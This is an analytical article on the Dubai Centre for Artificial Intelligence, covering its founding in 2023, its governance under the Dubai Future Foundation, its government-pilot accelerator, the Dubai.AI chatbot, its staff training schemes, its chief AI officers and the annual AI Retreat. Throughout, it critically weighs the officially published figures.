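# The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence: founding, programmes and the Dubai AI Seal

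## How the Centre was founded and who runs it

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI, or the Centre) is a government body in Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It helps the emirate's public departments adopt artificial intelligence. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Crown Prince of Dubai, launched it on 8 June 2023. The Dubai Future Foundation, a government foundation whose board he chairs, runs the Centre. The Centre pairs departments with AI companies in an accelerator programme, trains civil servants, helps to organise a policy meeting called the AI Retreat, and uses the Dubai AI Seal to certify companies that sell AI in Dubai. Almost all public information about this work comes from the Centre or other parts of Dubai's government, especially its press office, the Dubai Media Office.

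### Dubai's government and the Centre's parent bodies

The Centre belongs to Dubai's administration. Each emirate has its own ruler and administration beneath the federal government of the UAE. The Centre serves "government entities", the local term for Dubai's departments, authorities and other public bodies, such as Dubai Police and Dubai Municipality. The term excludes federal ministries.

However, the same people often hold office in both Dubai and the federal government. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is Ruler of Dubai and Prime Minister of the UAE. His son, Sheikh Hamdan, chairs Dubai's Executive Council, which works much like a cabinet for the emirate, and is now also the UAE's Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Defence. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the federal Minister of Cabinet Affairs at the time of the launch, was also the Foundation's managing director.

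Sheikh Mohammed launched the Dubai Future Foundation in April 2016 as an independent research endowment foundation, according to the Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid adopts Dubai Future Agenda and launches Dubai Future Foundation* (2016). He attached a fund of 1 billion dirhams (about $272 million) to it for innovation in sectors strategic to the UAE. The Foundation conducts research, holds international conferences and brings technology companies into government to try out their products.

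Digital Dubai, formally the Dubai Digital Authority, has a more administrative role. Sheikh Mohammed made it the emirate's official body for information technology, data, digital transformation and information security, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority*. Five existing organisations came under it, including the emirate's data, statistics and electronic security bodies. It also issues the AI policy that government entities follow.

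### The launch and its targets

Sheikh Hamdan announced the Centre at Area 2071, a Foundation site in Dubai's Emirates Towers where technology companies work with government. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier, and the announcement was mostly about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content. Sheikh Hamdan said Dubai's government would be the best in the world at deploying AI and encouraged its employees to start using generative tools in their work.

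The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence* has three targets with numbers attached, one of them very loose:

- training 1,000 government employees, from more than 30 entities, in the uses of generative AI;
- launching "dozens" of pilots, which are limited trials of an AI system before any decision to use it routinely;
- supporting more than 20 local and international technology startups.

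Officials also promised better government services and more productive employees, but put no figure on either. They set no deadline for any of the targets. All three targets are measures of activity, so the Centre could meet them without residents getting permits any faster. Sheikh Hamdan set a harder standard when he said he wanted the new tools to have "a clear impact and tangible results".

The National, a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, reported the same targets alongside an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add as much as $150 billion to Gulf economies. The Media Office forecast that the generative AI sector would grow from $10 billion in 2022 to $110.8 billion by 2030. Both figures help explain why a government would want such a centre in 2023, but neither is an estimate of what this one would contribute.

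### Oversight and leadership

At the launch, the Media Office named four bodies to oversee the Centre's goals and results: the Dubai Future Foundation, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), the Dubai Media Council and Digital Dubai. DEWA, a utility, is perhaps a surprising choice, and officials gave no reason for it. The Media Council's role is easier to understand, because media and communication was one of the two themes of the Centre's first round of pilots.

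The Centre's own account of the arrangement is not quite consistent. The *DCAI Impact Report*, the Centre's review of its first year, describes it as a joint venture of the Foundation, Digital Dubai and DEWA. But the report's list of founding members also includes the Media Council, the fourth overseer. Neither the Centre nor the Media Office explained how the overseers divide the work, or which of them decides if they disagree.

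Later descriptions point to the Foundation as the body in charge. By April 2024 the Dubai Protocol Department described the Centre as part of the Foundation. The Dubai Media Office's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place*, from early 2026, names only the Foundation as overseer. The Foundation, acting "through" the Centre, was also the formal partner in an AI trade and investment hub with a South African industry association (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai joins South Africa, Europe to launch global AI trade & investment hub*). The other three bodies may still have a say. DEWA's chief executive, Saeed Mohammed Al Tayer, at least has a seat on the Foundation's board, which Sheikh Mohammed restructured by decree in 2025 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees*).

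Saeed Al Falasi has led the Centre from the start. He was its director when it held its first meeting with government entities in June 2023, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI to establish dedicated taskforces within 30 government entities*, and is now its executive director. He also has other jobs at the Foundation. Business Today Middle East's *Saeed Al Falasi, Executive Director, Dubai Centre of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Area 2071 and Dubai Future Accelerators, the Foundation's programme for testing companies' products in government. His World Economic Forum profile, *Saeed Alfalasi*, gives his title as Executive Director of Future Design and Acceleration at the Foundation and does not mention the Centre. The Centre seems to be one part of a Foundation executive's portfolio rather than a separate agency with its own chief.

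### A mandate on legislation and ethics

The Centre is supposed to help departments predict what users need, analyse data and improve services, and to give government, companies and universities a place to work together. Officials also planned for it to run AI simulations of new policies and laws, so that decision-makers could compare their likely effects beforehand.

The Centre also has two tasks closer to governance, which are to "develop legislation on modern technology" and to study the ethical and social impact of generative AI, including how well its applications fit with human values "in Dubai and the world". The extent of its legislative role is unclear, because the same announcement also lists developing AI legislation as a focus for the four overseers. Al Falasi gave part of the job to the AI task forces inside government entities, which he said would explore "flexible and appropriate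 regulatory frameworks" for the public sector's use of AI.

In Dubai, the Ruler issues laws and decrees, and the Executive Council issues resolutions, so the Centre probably cannot make legislation in the ordinary sense. It most likely researches, drafts and proposes rules for others to adopt.

Dubai has relied on federal work for AI ethics. The UAE cabinet published a charter of 12 principles for developing and using AI, covering matters such as safety standards and fair treatment. Al Falasi said the emirate would abide by it, as Zawya reported in *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance*. That commitment is sensible for a city government, but it is not a study of social impact.

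The Centre's first-year report covers eleven projects, including task forces, pilots and a prompt-writing championship. None is a draft law, a published ethics study or a policy simulation. The closest is the AI Retreat of June 2024, whose organisers intended its discussions to produce reports that would inform later policy. The Centre may have advised on rules in private, as government bodies often do, but the report gives no example.

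### Legal status

Dubai normally creates public authorities by law. For example, the Government of Dubai's *Law No 9 of 2022 Regulating the Provision of Digital Services* (2022) cites Law No. 1 of 2021 as the law that established Digital Dubai, and that earlier law gave the authority its own legal identity. The Foundation also has a basis in legislation, through a 2015 law on the Museum of the Future that Sheikh Mohammed amended in 2016. Gulf News reported in *Law on foundation for Museum of the Future issued* that the amendment renamed the Dubai Future Foundation as the Dubai Foundation for the Museum of the Future. The report probably reversed the two names, since the organisation is now called the Dubai Future Foundation.

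The launch announcement, the first-year report and The National's coverage contain no mention, for the Centre, of a founding law or decree, a budget, or any power to inspect, fine or give orders. A legal instrument may still exist, because a decree or an internal decision of the Foundation's board could have been published in the official gazette or on Dubai's legislation portal without being announced in a press release.

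The Centre is most likely a unit of the Foundation, not a separate legal entity. That would explain why the Foundation signs partnerships through it, and why Abdulaziz AlJaziri, the Foundation's deputy chief executive, signed the closing remarks of the Centre's first-year report. The Centre's money would then come from the Foundation or the other overseers, although nobody has published an amount.

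If this reading is right, the Centre influences departments through persuasion, useful services and the backing of its patron, Sheikh Hamdan. His backing matters a lot because he chairs both the Foundation's board and the Executive Council, which gives department heads good reason to cooperate with the Centre even if they have no legal duty to.

### The Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI

Ten months after the launch, the Centre acquired a larger plan to carry out. On 29 April 2024 Sheikh Hamdan announced the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, a yearly programme that officials are supposed to review and extend with new projects every year. He described the first phase in the Dubai Protocol Department's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It had five main measures:

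- a chief AI officer in every government entity, responsible for its AI plans;
- an incubator for companies in AI and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains);
- an AI Week in schools and universities;
- a new commercial licence for AI companies;
- land for data centres.

The announcement named a role for the Centre in only one of these, assessing the candidates for chief AI officer. It gave the Centre no role in the licence, the land or the incubator, which are matters of business regulation and property. The Centre's role has since grown, or officials have described it more broadly. The Centre and the federal National Program for Artificial Intelligence organised the 2024 AI Retreat, the first event under the Blueprint according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces that AI Retreat will become annual fixture* (2024). In June 2026 the Foundation's chief executive,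 Khalfan Belhoul, said that the Centre implements the Blueprint together with government entities and technology companies (Dubai Media Office, *DFF and IBM global study shows UAE ahead of peers*).

The plan's official website, *Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI*, lists the Centre among the Blueprint's initiatives, although the Centre predates the Blueprint. The list also includes the Dubai AI Seal, the chief AI officers, a regulatory sandbox (a scheme for testing new products under adapted rules) and the Dubai AI Campus, a cluster of AI companies. The head of the Dubai International Financial Centre Authority said that the campus had reached its target of 500 companies two years early, as Sky News Arabia reported in *"دبي المالي العالمي" يستهدف الوصول إلى 1000 شركة للذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030*. Although the campus is a Blueprint project, the credit for this progress belongs mainly to the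 financial centre, which now aims to have 1,000 AI companies and 5,000 jobs by 2030.

The economic goals are much bigger, and harder to attribute to the Blueprint. Sheikh Hamdan said it would help Dubai generate 100 billion dirhams a year from the digital economy and raise productivity by 50 percent, both targets of D33, the city's ten-year economic agenda. Zawya's *Dubai's Universal Blueprint for AI set to contribute additional $27.2bln* treated the first figure as extra money that the Blueprint would bring in, but the official text gives it as a goal for digital transformation as a whole, of which AI is one part. Sheikh Mohammed had already put the value of Dubai's digital economy at 100 billion dirhams when he created Digital Dubai in 2021. Without a starting figure and a method of counting, it would be hard to tell whether the Blueprint had raised the total.

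### What changed in 2026

The Centre's leadership appears stable. Al Falasi was still its executive director in June 2026, and in November Sheikh Hamdan was still chairman of the Foundation's board. No change to the Centre's own structure or mandate appears to have been published, but the institutions around it did change.

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It combines AI oversight, digital government and data regulation in one national body reporting to the UAE cabinet, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence leads it. Omar Sultan Al Olama held that post when he attended the Centre's launch three years earlier. The new authority works with federal entities, so Dubai's own departments probably remain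 with Digital Dubai and the Centre. However, if the authority writes national rules on AI, the Centre's legislative task will shrink because Dubai will have less left to draft.

In May 2026 Sheikh Hamdan launched a large two-year plan to move the private sector to agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He directed the Dubai Chamber of Commerce to set up incubators and funds for the plan, as the Dubai Media Office reported in *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai private sector shift to Agentic AI*. A separate committee on future technology and the digital economy, which he also chairs, reviewed the plan in June. Business adoption is therefore overseen separately from the Centre, even though the Centre works with AI companies and certifies them.

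At the AI Retreat on 18 November 2026, Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent, an initiative to make AI agents a basic part of how Dubai's government works, according to Emarat Al Youm's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). He approved 93 agents, which officials expect to free 812,000 working hours and save 151 million dirhams (about $41 million), as Saseendran reported in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*. These figures are projections made at approval, and any measured savings will have to come later from the departments that use the agents.

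## The accelerator and its government pilots

The Centre's accelerator brings AI companies to Dubai for eight weeks to work on problems that government entities have chosen. The Centre runs it with Dubai Future Accelerators, another Foundation programme, and completed one cycle in 2023 and another in 2025.

### From a department's problem to a pilot

Staff at government entities first identify tasks that go slowly or badly, and the Centre helps turn these into use cases. AI companies from around the world apply, and a committee that includes AI experts evaluates their proposals. The Centre then invites the successful companies to Area 2071, where they build and test a system with the entity's staff. *15 AI Use Cases in Government*, Dubai Future Foundation's 2025 report on the first cycle, calls this last stage a sandbox with a "supportive regulatory environment", but does not list any rules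 that were relaxed.

One of the fifteen use cases is lost property. Dubai law requires anyone who finds an item to hand it to the police within 48 hours, and finders can receive a reward of up to 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600). Police or airport staff then have to match found items with those reported missing. The labels often make this difficult. If a clerk logs a kandora, the long robe worn by many Emirati men, as a shirt, a search for "kandora" will miss it.

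The Foundation proposed a search engine that would compare photographs and descriptions with the items in the database and find the closest matches by features such as colour, shape and unusual markings. The owner of the kandora might find it this way even though the record says "shirt".

The Foundation suggested that Dubai Police "or any other entity" could use the system, but it has not published the company's name or any test results. The police could test the software on several hundred items they had already returned, by hiding the links to their owners and counting how often it found the right match. They could then compare that score with that of their existing search, and check how often the software suggested somebody else's property.

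### The 2023 cycle and its conflicting counts

The first cycle drew 615 startups from 55 countries, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI’s Accelerator Programs attract 615 startups from 55 countries*. The Centre chose 30 of them. It divided the programme into two tracks, one for government services and one for media and communications. The second included making content, personalising advertisements and planning campaigns.

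Officials have since published several sets of totals. The first appeared in March 2024 in the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence hosts AI Majlis for 33 government teams*. The Centre's first-year report, *1 Year Retrospective*, gives different totals. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Dubai Launches Second Cycle of AI Accelerator to Transform Government Services*, published in August 2025, gives a still higher number of use cases.

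| Account | Entities | Companies | Use cases or projects | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai Media Office, March 2024 | 33 | 30 | over 100 challenges, over 300 projects | 72, still to be developed |
| Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, first-year report | 30 | 28 | 104 use cases | 72 approved |
| Entrepreneur Middle East, August 2025 | not given | 615 applicants | 183 use cases | 75 |
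| Dubai Future Foundation, 2025 | 33 | 28 named | 183 potential use cases | 75 executed |

The company figures are the easiest to reconcile. The Centre selected 30 companies and the Foundation's acknowledgements list 28, so two probably withdrew or never ran a pilot. The Media Office may have repeated the original figure of 30 in March 2024.

The two use-case totals, 183 and 104, probably belong to different stages. The Foundation describes the 183 as a bank of ideas from the Centre's early work with all 33 entities. The 104 fits the Media Office's "more than 100" challenges and is most likely the shorter list that companies worked on. The "more than 300 projects" are harder to explain, but they were probably proposals, with several companies answering the same challenge, since thirty companies could hardly have built ten working systems each in eight weeks.

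Three pilots may have joined the original 72 later, or the total of 75 may come from a recount. Neither the Centre nor the Foundation listed the individual pilots, so outsiders cannot check either total. Both totals meet the launch target of "dozens" of pilots. The Centre sorted the pilots into four groups: chatbots, internal processes such as human resources and finance, translation, and avatars for public awareness.

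It is also unclear when the companies finished the work. The Centre dated the launch of the 72 pilots to November 2023 and reported 72 "pilot executions" in eight weeks. Four months later, the Dubai Media Office wrote that 72 projects "will be developed". The Foundation later described a three-month sandbox and 75 completed pilots. Perhaps the companies built prototypes during the eight weeks, the entities approved 72 of them, and development continued. If so, many of the 2023 "executions" were early demonstrations.

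### What a completed pilot shows

A completed pilot shows that an entity had a problem its staff would spend time on, and that a company could build something for it quickly. This has some value because public bodies can take longer than eight weeks just to choose a supplier, and a cheap trial may stop them from buying a bad product.

A pilot can succeed as a demonstration and still be of little use. A translation tool might write fluent Arabic during a demonstration but later get the conditions of a building permit wrong. To know whether the tool helped, the department would need to compare its errors, speed and cost with those of the translators or software it already had, and check whether staff kept using the tool after the company left. Neither the Centre nor the Foundation explained in their reports what a pilot had to achieve to count as completed, so the 72 could include both tools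 in daily use and tools abandoned after the demonstration.

### The "15 AI Use Cases in Government" report

The Foundation's 2025 report would be the natural place to publish such comparisons. The Centre listed a "Top 20" in its first-year report, but the Foundation later published 15 opportunities without explaining the change. These 15 range from customs and hiring to libraries and ancient manuscripts. Khalfan Belhoul, the Foundation's chief executive, calls them the "most critical and high-impact opportunities" for improving public services with AI.

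Most chapters describe a worldwide problem, then the situation in Dubai, and then what AI could do about it, with very little about the pilots themselves. The customs chapter comes closest to describing a pilot. It describes authorities "piloting" systems that analyse shipping manifests and look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images, but the Foundation gives no detection rate or count of false alarms.

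Most of the benefits are projections. The Dubai Future Foundation forecasts that AI could cut customer service processing times by up to 50 percent and resolve about 45 percent of cases without a human. In healthcare, it suggests a 40 percent improvement in diagnostic accuracy and a possible 20 percent rise in cancer survival. It gives no source or calculation for these figures. The cancer figure is especially doubtful, because establishing a gain of that size would require clinical trials and the chapter cites none.

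The lost-property forecast is inconsistent. In the text, the new system "will triple" the number of items returned, but a graphic beside it shows a "300% increase", which would quadruple it. The Foundation does not give the current number of returns, so neither version could be checked later.

Some of the supporting figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. The claim that bots can answer up to 80 percent of routine inquiries comes from Zendesk, which makes customer service software. That may be true for some of its customers, but shoppers mostly ask about deliveries and refunds, and a wrong answer about a residency permit could harm someone much more than a late parcel would.

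Other figures come from better research but are applied to the wrong task. The Foundation cites a study in Nature of Ithaca, an AI tool from Google DeepMind that restores damaged ancient Greek texts. Ithaca alone was 62 percent accurate, and historians who used it improved from 25 to 72 percent. In the chapter on digital models of historical sites, however, the Foundation presents Ithaca's measured 62 percent accuracy in restoring texts as a possible improvement in the accuracy of "historical reconstructions".

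The manuscripts chapter makes a similar leap when it cites text-recognition accuracy of 94.61 percent for Carolingian minuscule, a medieval script for Latin, and then projects up to 95 percent for complex Arabic scripts. Arabic letters join together and change shape within a word, so high accuracy on Latin manuscripts is weak evidence about Arabic ones.

The foreword and the investment chapter also give different amounts for AI's economic contribution to the UAE. AI could contribute nearly 14 percent of the country's GDP by 2030 according to the foreword, while in the investment chapter the UAE would capture nearly 14 percent of a $320 billion gain for the whole Middle East.

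The Foundation disclosed that it used generative AI to help write the text, create images and gather statistics from international reports. This research also informed its choice of use cases. AI may have introduced some of the errors, although people compiling statistics in a hurry make similar mistakes. Either way, someone should have checked the figures against their sources before publication.

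To its credit, the Foundation acknowledges that the work is preliminary. It wrote that lessons about deployment, risk and ethics would come from "ongoing real-world pilots" in later phases, and it warned readers not to treat the findings as recommendations to adopt anything. This caution is inconsistent with its conclusion that the pilots' success proves AI can reshape government. The report is a useful list of ideas for other cities, but it does not evaluate Dubai's pilots.

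### The Dubai.AI chatbot

Dubai.AI, a chatbot that answers questions about the city and its services, is the product the public is most likely to have encountered. Digital Dubai developed it in partnership with the Centre. According to the Centre, it launched on 11 October 2023 during a conference on generative AI.

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence also says that Digital Dubai developed the chatbot from the 72 use cases piloted in the accelerator. But according to the same report, those pilots launched in November, a month after the chatbot. The chatbot may have drawn on ideas or early prototypes from the accelerator, but it could not have drawn on the results of 72 finished pilots.

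Dubai.AI appears to have grown since then. The trade site IT Voice reports that it offers more than 180 digital services in English and Arabic through the web, a mobile app and WhatsApp. IT Voice gives 2024 as the launch year, which may refer to a later or wider release. Dubai.AI is a better example of deployment than most of the pilots because residents can use it.

The Dubai Future Foundation describes Dubai.AI alongside U-Ask, a federal government chatbot, and writes that "these AI chatbots" can handle over 60 percent of routine inquiries, cutting departments' operating costs by 35 percent and improving service delivery times by 25 percent. It cites no source for the three figures and does not describe any measurement behind them.

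Even the 60 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. An inquiry counted as "handled" might have been answered correctly, or the person asking might have given up and phoned the department. The cost figure is stranger, because a 35 percent cut in departments' total operating costs would be obvious in Dubai's budget. The Foundation probably meant the cost of answering inquiries, or a saving that chatbots might achieve in future.

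### The second cycle in 2025

The Centre planned a second cycle for the last quarter of 2024 but did not open applications until August 2025, as The Tribune's *Dubai's AI Accelerator calls on tech innovators* shows. The Dubai Future Foundation offered to pay for eight weeks of travel and accommodation and took no equity in the companies, according to its *Join the 2nd Cycle of Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence’s Accelerator Program*. It asked for proposals to improve existing services, create new ones, make internal work more efficient or remove barriers to access. The residency ran from 6 October to 28 November.

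The Dubai Media Office's *Second Edition of the DCAI Accelerator Program* reports more than 1,300 applications, including some from large companies such as IBM, Capgemini and the Emirati telecoms group e&. Interest may not have doubled since 2023, even though the figure is about twice as high, because the earlier figure counted startups and one company may be able to submit several applications. About 20 entities submitted 105 use cases, of which the Centre put forward 15.

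About one use case in seven went forward in this cycle, compared with about two in five in the first (75 pilots from 183 potential use cases). The Centre did not give a reason for the change, but it seems sensible because staff can give each of the 15 projects more attention, and it should be easier to find out later which ones continued.

At the closing demonstration day, companies presented their work to chief AI officers from across the government. The Dubai Media Office's *DCAI showcases new wave of AI solutions transforming government services* describes ten kinds of system:

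- productivity tools for employees;
- assistants for call-centre teams;
- agents for customer complaints;
- predictive analytics for financial systems;
- automated data management;
- population surveys;
- preservation and restoration of archaeological artefacts;
- sports itineraries;
- self-assessment of patients' symptoms;
- deployment of ambulances.

The last two need far more careful testing than the others, such as the sports itineraries, because a symptom checker that misses a heart attack could kill someone. The obvious measure for ambulances is response time, which the ambulance service could compare before and after a trial. The Media Office published no such figures for any of the ten.

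It had also promised in October to announce the winning startups and solutions after testing and implementation, but the December announcement lists no winners. The companies kept full ownership of their intellectual property, so an entity that wanted to keep using a prototype would presumably have to license or buy it.

### Contracts, deployments and the 2026 programme

Neither the Centre's announcements nor the Foundation's report includes the name of a contract that followed from a pilot in either cycle. Departments may still have bought some of the systems, since governments do not publicise every purchase and companies often announce sales themselves.

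More than 90 AI applications were in use in 20 Dubai government entities by November 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* (2026), but some or all of them may have started outside the accelerator. That month Sheikh Hamdan also launched 93 AI agents for human resources, finance and procurement, as Saseendran reported. Several pilots from 2023 dealt with similar office work, but this does not show that the agents were developed from them.

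The Foundation has not announced a third cycle under the old name, but in October 2026 it launched what amounts to a successor, which The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) called an agentic AI accelerator. The Centre organises it within Dubai Future Accelerators, with Digital Dubai and the Dubai Electronic Security Center. In the first phase, 33 entities will take part and the organisers will assess more than 300 use cases, according to Al Bayan's *«دبي للمستقبل» تطوّر الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

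Unlike the earlier cycles, the new programme will have entities work with companies that hold the Dubai AI Seal, so the Centre's certificate now has a direct use in choosing partners. The security centre is also now an organiser from the start. Its chief executive, Yousuf Al Shaibani, said that security had to be part of every stage, from planning to operation. Security matters more for agents than for most of the 2023 pilots, because an agent with access to government systems can change a record or submit a form, and a mistake or a successful attack could do real damage before anyone notices.

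## Training, chief AI officers and the AI Retreat

The accelerator depended on department staff who could pick a sensible task and help a company test its software on it. The Centre began organising those staff in June 2023, within weeks of its launch, and has since tried to reach the wider workforce through training, regular meetings and an annual policy event.

### Task forces and the AI Majlis

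At its first meeting with departments, the Centre announced AI task forces in 30 government entities, which the Dubai Media Office described as acting under Sheikh Hamdan's directives. The task forces started in August. In its first-year report, the Centre counted 31 entities with a task force, 31 AI leads and 202 team representatives. That averages six or seven representatives per entity, enough to find tasks for AI but few for an organisation the size of Dubai Police.

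The Centre also brings the entities together in the AI Majlis, a series of meetings named after the traditional Gulf gathering for discussing shared business. It held four sessions in its first year, and 33 entities took part. At the March 2024 session, participants talked about global trends in AI, the need for legislation and ways to support young specialists, according to the Dubai Media Office. Omar Al Olama, the federal AI minister, urged them to exchange knowledge and work towards a common goal.

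The Media Office reported no decision or instruction from the meeting, so the Majlis seems to be a place for advice. Such advice can still be useful, since a department that has tried a bad transcription tool could save several others from buying it.

### Staff training and the 1,000-employee target

The Centre built its training programme around the task forces and divided it into three parts:

- awareness sessions on generative AI;
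- guidance on developing use cases and choosing between them;
- sessions for executives on putting use cases into practice.

The Centre's first-year report does not give the length of these sessions or the number of people who attended. Nobody has published a count of the employees trained, so there is no good evidence that the Centre met its launch target of 1,000. The nearest figure is the membership of the task forces, which is 233 people at most. The Centre could easily have reached the other 767 by holding one awareness session for 25 people in each of the 31 entities.

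The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025) reports a survey of government employees by Dubai's human resources department and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government. In it, 97 percent thought generative AI had a positive effect on government operations, and 94 percent were optimistic about its effect on the workplace. The results suggest that staff are willing to use the tools, though some may hesitate to criticise a government priority in a survey by the government's own personnel department. Neither figure shows how many people can use the tools well, and attendance would also be a weak measure of skill.

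Other organisations now do much of the training, so even a clear rise in employees' skills would be difficult to credit to the Centre. Dubai AI Week (2025) listed an AI literacy framework from Dubai Health and an agreement between the Dubai Health Authority and ESCP Business School to train healthcare leaders. The Dubai Media Office reported that Digital Dubai launched its own programme for the government workforce in April 2026, with the support of the head of the human resources department.

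### One Million Prompters

One Million Prompters is a separate scheme, open to the public worldwide. Sheikh Hamdan launched it in May 2024 to train and certify one million people within three years in prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions that get good results from generative AI. It offers courses in English and Arabic.

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence also wrote that the scheme would make 3 million participants "prompt literate", but did not explain how this differs from being certified. It may have expected about one in three participants to earn a certificate.

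To meet its May 2027 deadline, the scheme would need to certify almost 28,000 people a month. As of December 2026, neither the Centre nor the Foundation appears to have published the number certified. The first-year report came too early for a useful figure, but officials also left the scheme out of their summaries of Dubai AI Week in April 2025, when it was almost a year old. Since they publish attendance figures for nearly everything else, the total is probably well short of a million, although they may be waiting until the deadline to publish it.

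A related competition, the Global Prompt Engineering Championship, drew more than 2,000 registrations in 2024 and nearly 3,800 participants in 2025. The 2025 participants competed for 1 million dirhams (about $272,000) in art, video, gaming and coding. Contest entrants don't count towards the million certificates.

In November 2026, 20 finalists competed for the same prize in a contest called AI Grandmaster, where they had to build applications with advanced AI tools within a time limit. Saseendran treats it as the championship's next edition. The name and format probably changed because careful wording matters less with newer models than it did in 2024.

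### Chief AI officers

Under the Blueprint, every government entity was to have a chief AI officer. Sheikh Hamdan approved the first 22 in June 2024 (Gulf News, *Chief AI Officers appointed in 22 Dubai government entities*). By October 2025 the Centre was consulting officers from 27 entities, fewer than the 33 entities that had worked with it in 2023, though other entities may also have had officers.

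The officers lead "specialized plans and programs" for AI in their own entities, according to Economy Middle East. The 81-project AI strategy that Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority launched in April 2025 is probably typical of these plans. It covers areas such as predictive maintenance and driver assessment, and aims to cut travel time by up to 30 percent. In an interview for Gulf News' *How Dubai is using AI to transform public services*, Digital Dubai's chief AI officer, Ali Al Khajah, called the Centre one of the city's biggest milestones.

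The Centre credits the officers with generating more than 100 potential government services, though they had been in their jobs for only a few months when it published the claim. The Centre may have counted the same ideas twice, because the number is close to the 104 use cases from the 2023 accelerator, which ended before Sheikh Hamdan appointed any of the officers.

The Centre probably cannot give these officers orders. It assessed the candidates and convenes the officers, but they work for their own entities and owe their appointments to Sheikh Hamdan. The pressure on departments has also come from him. In April 2025, according to Dubai AI Week, he promised an assessment of how well each entity was using AI in its work and preparing its staff for it. He did not say which body would carry it out, and no results appear to have come out since.

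Six months later, Sheikh Hamdan approved a Dubai AI Acceleration Taskforce at a meeting of the Higher Committee for Future Technology Development and the Digital Economy, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai’s digital transformation* (2025). Middle East AI News' *Dubai announces task force to accelerate AI adoption* (2025) reports that the taskforce followed from the Centre's talks with chief AI officers about what was holding them back. It is meant to speed up decisions and help entities work together. It will also oversee implementation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sheikh Hamdan Approves New AI Initiatives to Strengthen Dubai’s Digital Future*.

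Dubai would have needed the Taskforce less if the Centre had been able to direct departments. The Centre may sit on the Taskforce, or even lead it, but the published accounts attribute only the consultations to the Centre.

At the same meeting, Sheikh Hamdan approved a shared platform where entities can build AI systems in a secure environment with ready-made services. This may help the officers more than another committee would, because a small department could try an idea without buying its own infrastructure.

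In November 2025 the Crown Prince met the officers during the federal government's annual meetings in Abu Dhabi, according to Al Jundi's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025). Meetings like this give the Centre some informal influence, since an officer who ignores its advice may later have to explain a lack of progress to him.

### The AI Retreat in 2024 and 2025

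The first AI Retreat took place at the Museum of the Future and Area 2071 on 11 June 2024. About 2,500 people attended, including around 50 chief executives of technology companies. The policy discussions were held at four roundtables on funding, computing infrastructure, data regulation and talent.

During the rest of the day, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Oracle, Amazon, SAP and Nvidia ran workshops, and staff from OpenAI and Palantir spoke on a panel about the government's role in policy and regulation. These companies know the technology well, but they also sell it to governments and have an interest in light regulation. The Dubai Media Office named no panellist from a university or consumer group.

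Sheikh Hamdan made the Retreat an annual event, and the second edition took place during the first Dubai AI Week, from 21 to 25 April 2025. Only about 150 officials and experts took part this time, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends launch of Dubai AI Week 2025* (2025). They held four closed roundtables on almost the same subjects as the year before.

Attendance fell from 2,500 to 150 because the Centre had moved the workshops, exhibitions and competitions into the rest of the week, which had ten main events and more than 30,000 participants, about 10,000 of them school students. The week also included the first awards of the Dubai AI Seal. A closed meeting of 150 people is probably better for a frank discussion of data rules, but it leaves outsiders with little idea what anyone agreed.

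In a speech at the 2025 Retreat, Al Olama said that most of the world talks about AI in terms of innovation and regulation, while the UAE had adopted a third idea, acceleration.

### What happened to the April 2026 edition

Sheikh Hamdan wanted the next AI Week to be twice as big, with 20 events. The Dubai Media Office announced it for 6 to 9 April 2026, but it almost certainly did not take place then.

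In March, The National (2026) reported that organisers across the region were postponing events because of continuing Iranian attacks. Art Dubai, for example, moved from April to May, and the Arabian Travel Market from May to August. The newspaper did not mention AI Week, but parts of its programme reappeared in the autumn. The Dubai AI Festival, one of the main events of the 2025 week, was rescheduled for 26 and 27 October, according to Al Bayan's *دبي تجمع قادة التكنولوجيا والمستثمرين في مهرجان الذكاء الاصطناعي 26 الجاري* (2026). The Retreat followed on 18 November, the first day of a new event, Dubai Future Week.

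The attacks are the most likely reason for the change, although officials do not seem to have given a reason. The Dubai Media Office's *Under Hamdan bin Mohammed’s directives, Dubai Future Week to be held* describes the new week as the next stage in the Foundation's events, bringing together the communities of AI Week and the Dubai Future Forum. The organisers expected more than 10,000 participants, about a third of the attendance at AI Week 2025.

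The 2026 Retreat was again a closed meeting. Al Bayan reported that its two themes were reviewing what Dubai had achieved and deciding which bodies should lead the next initiatives. The heads of Dubai's health and education authorities joined a panel on moving from pilots to daily operations, a step that the accelerator's public record does not cover.

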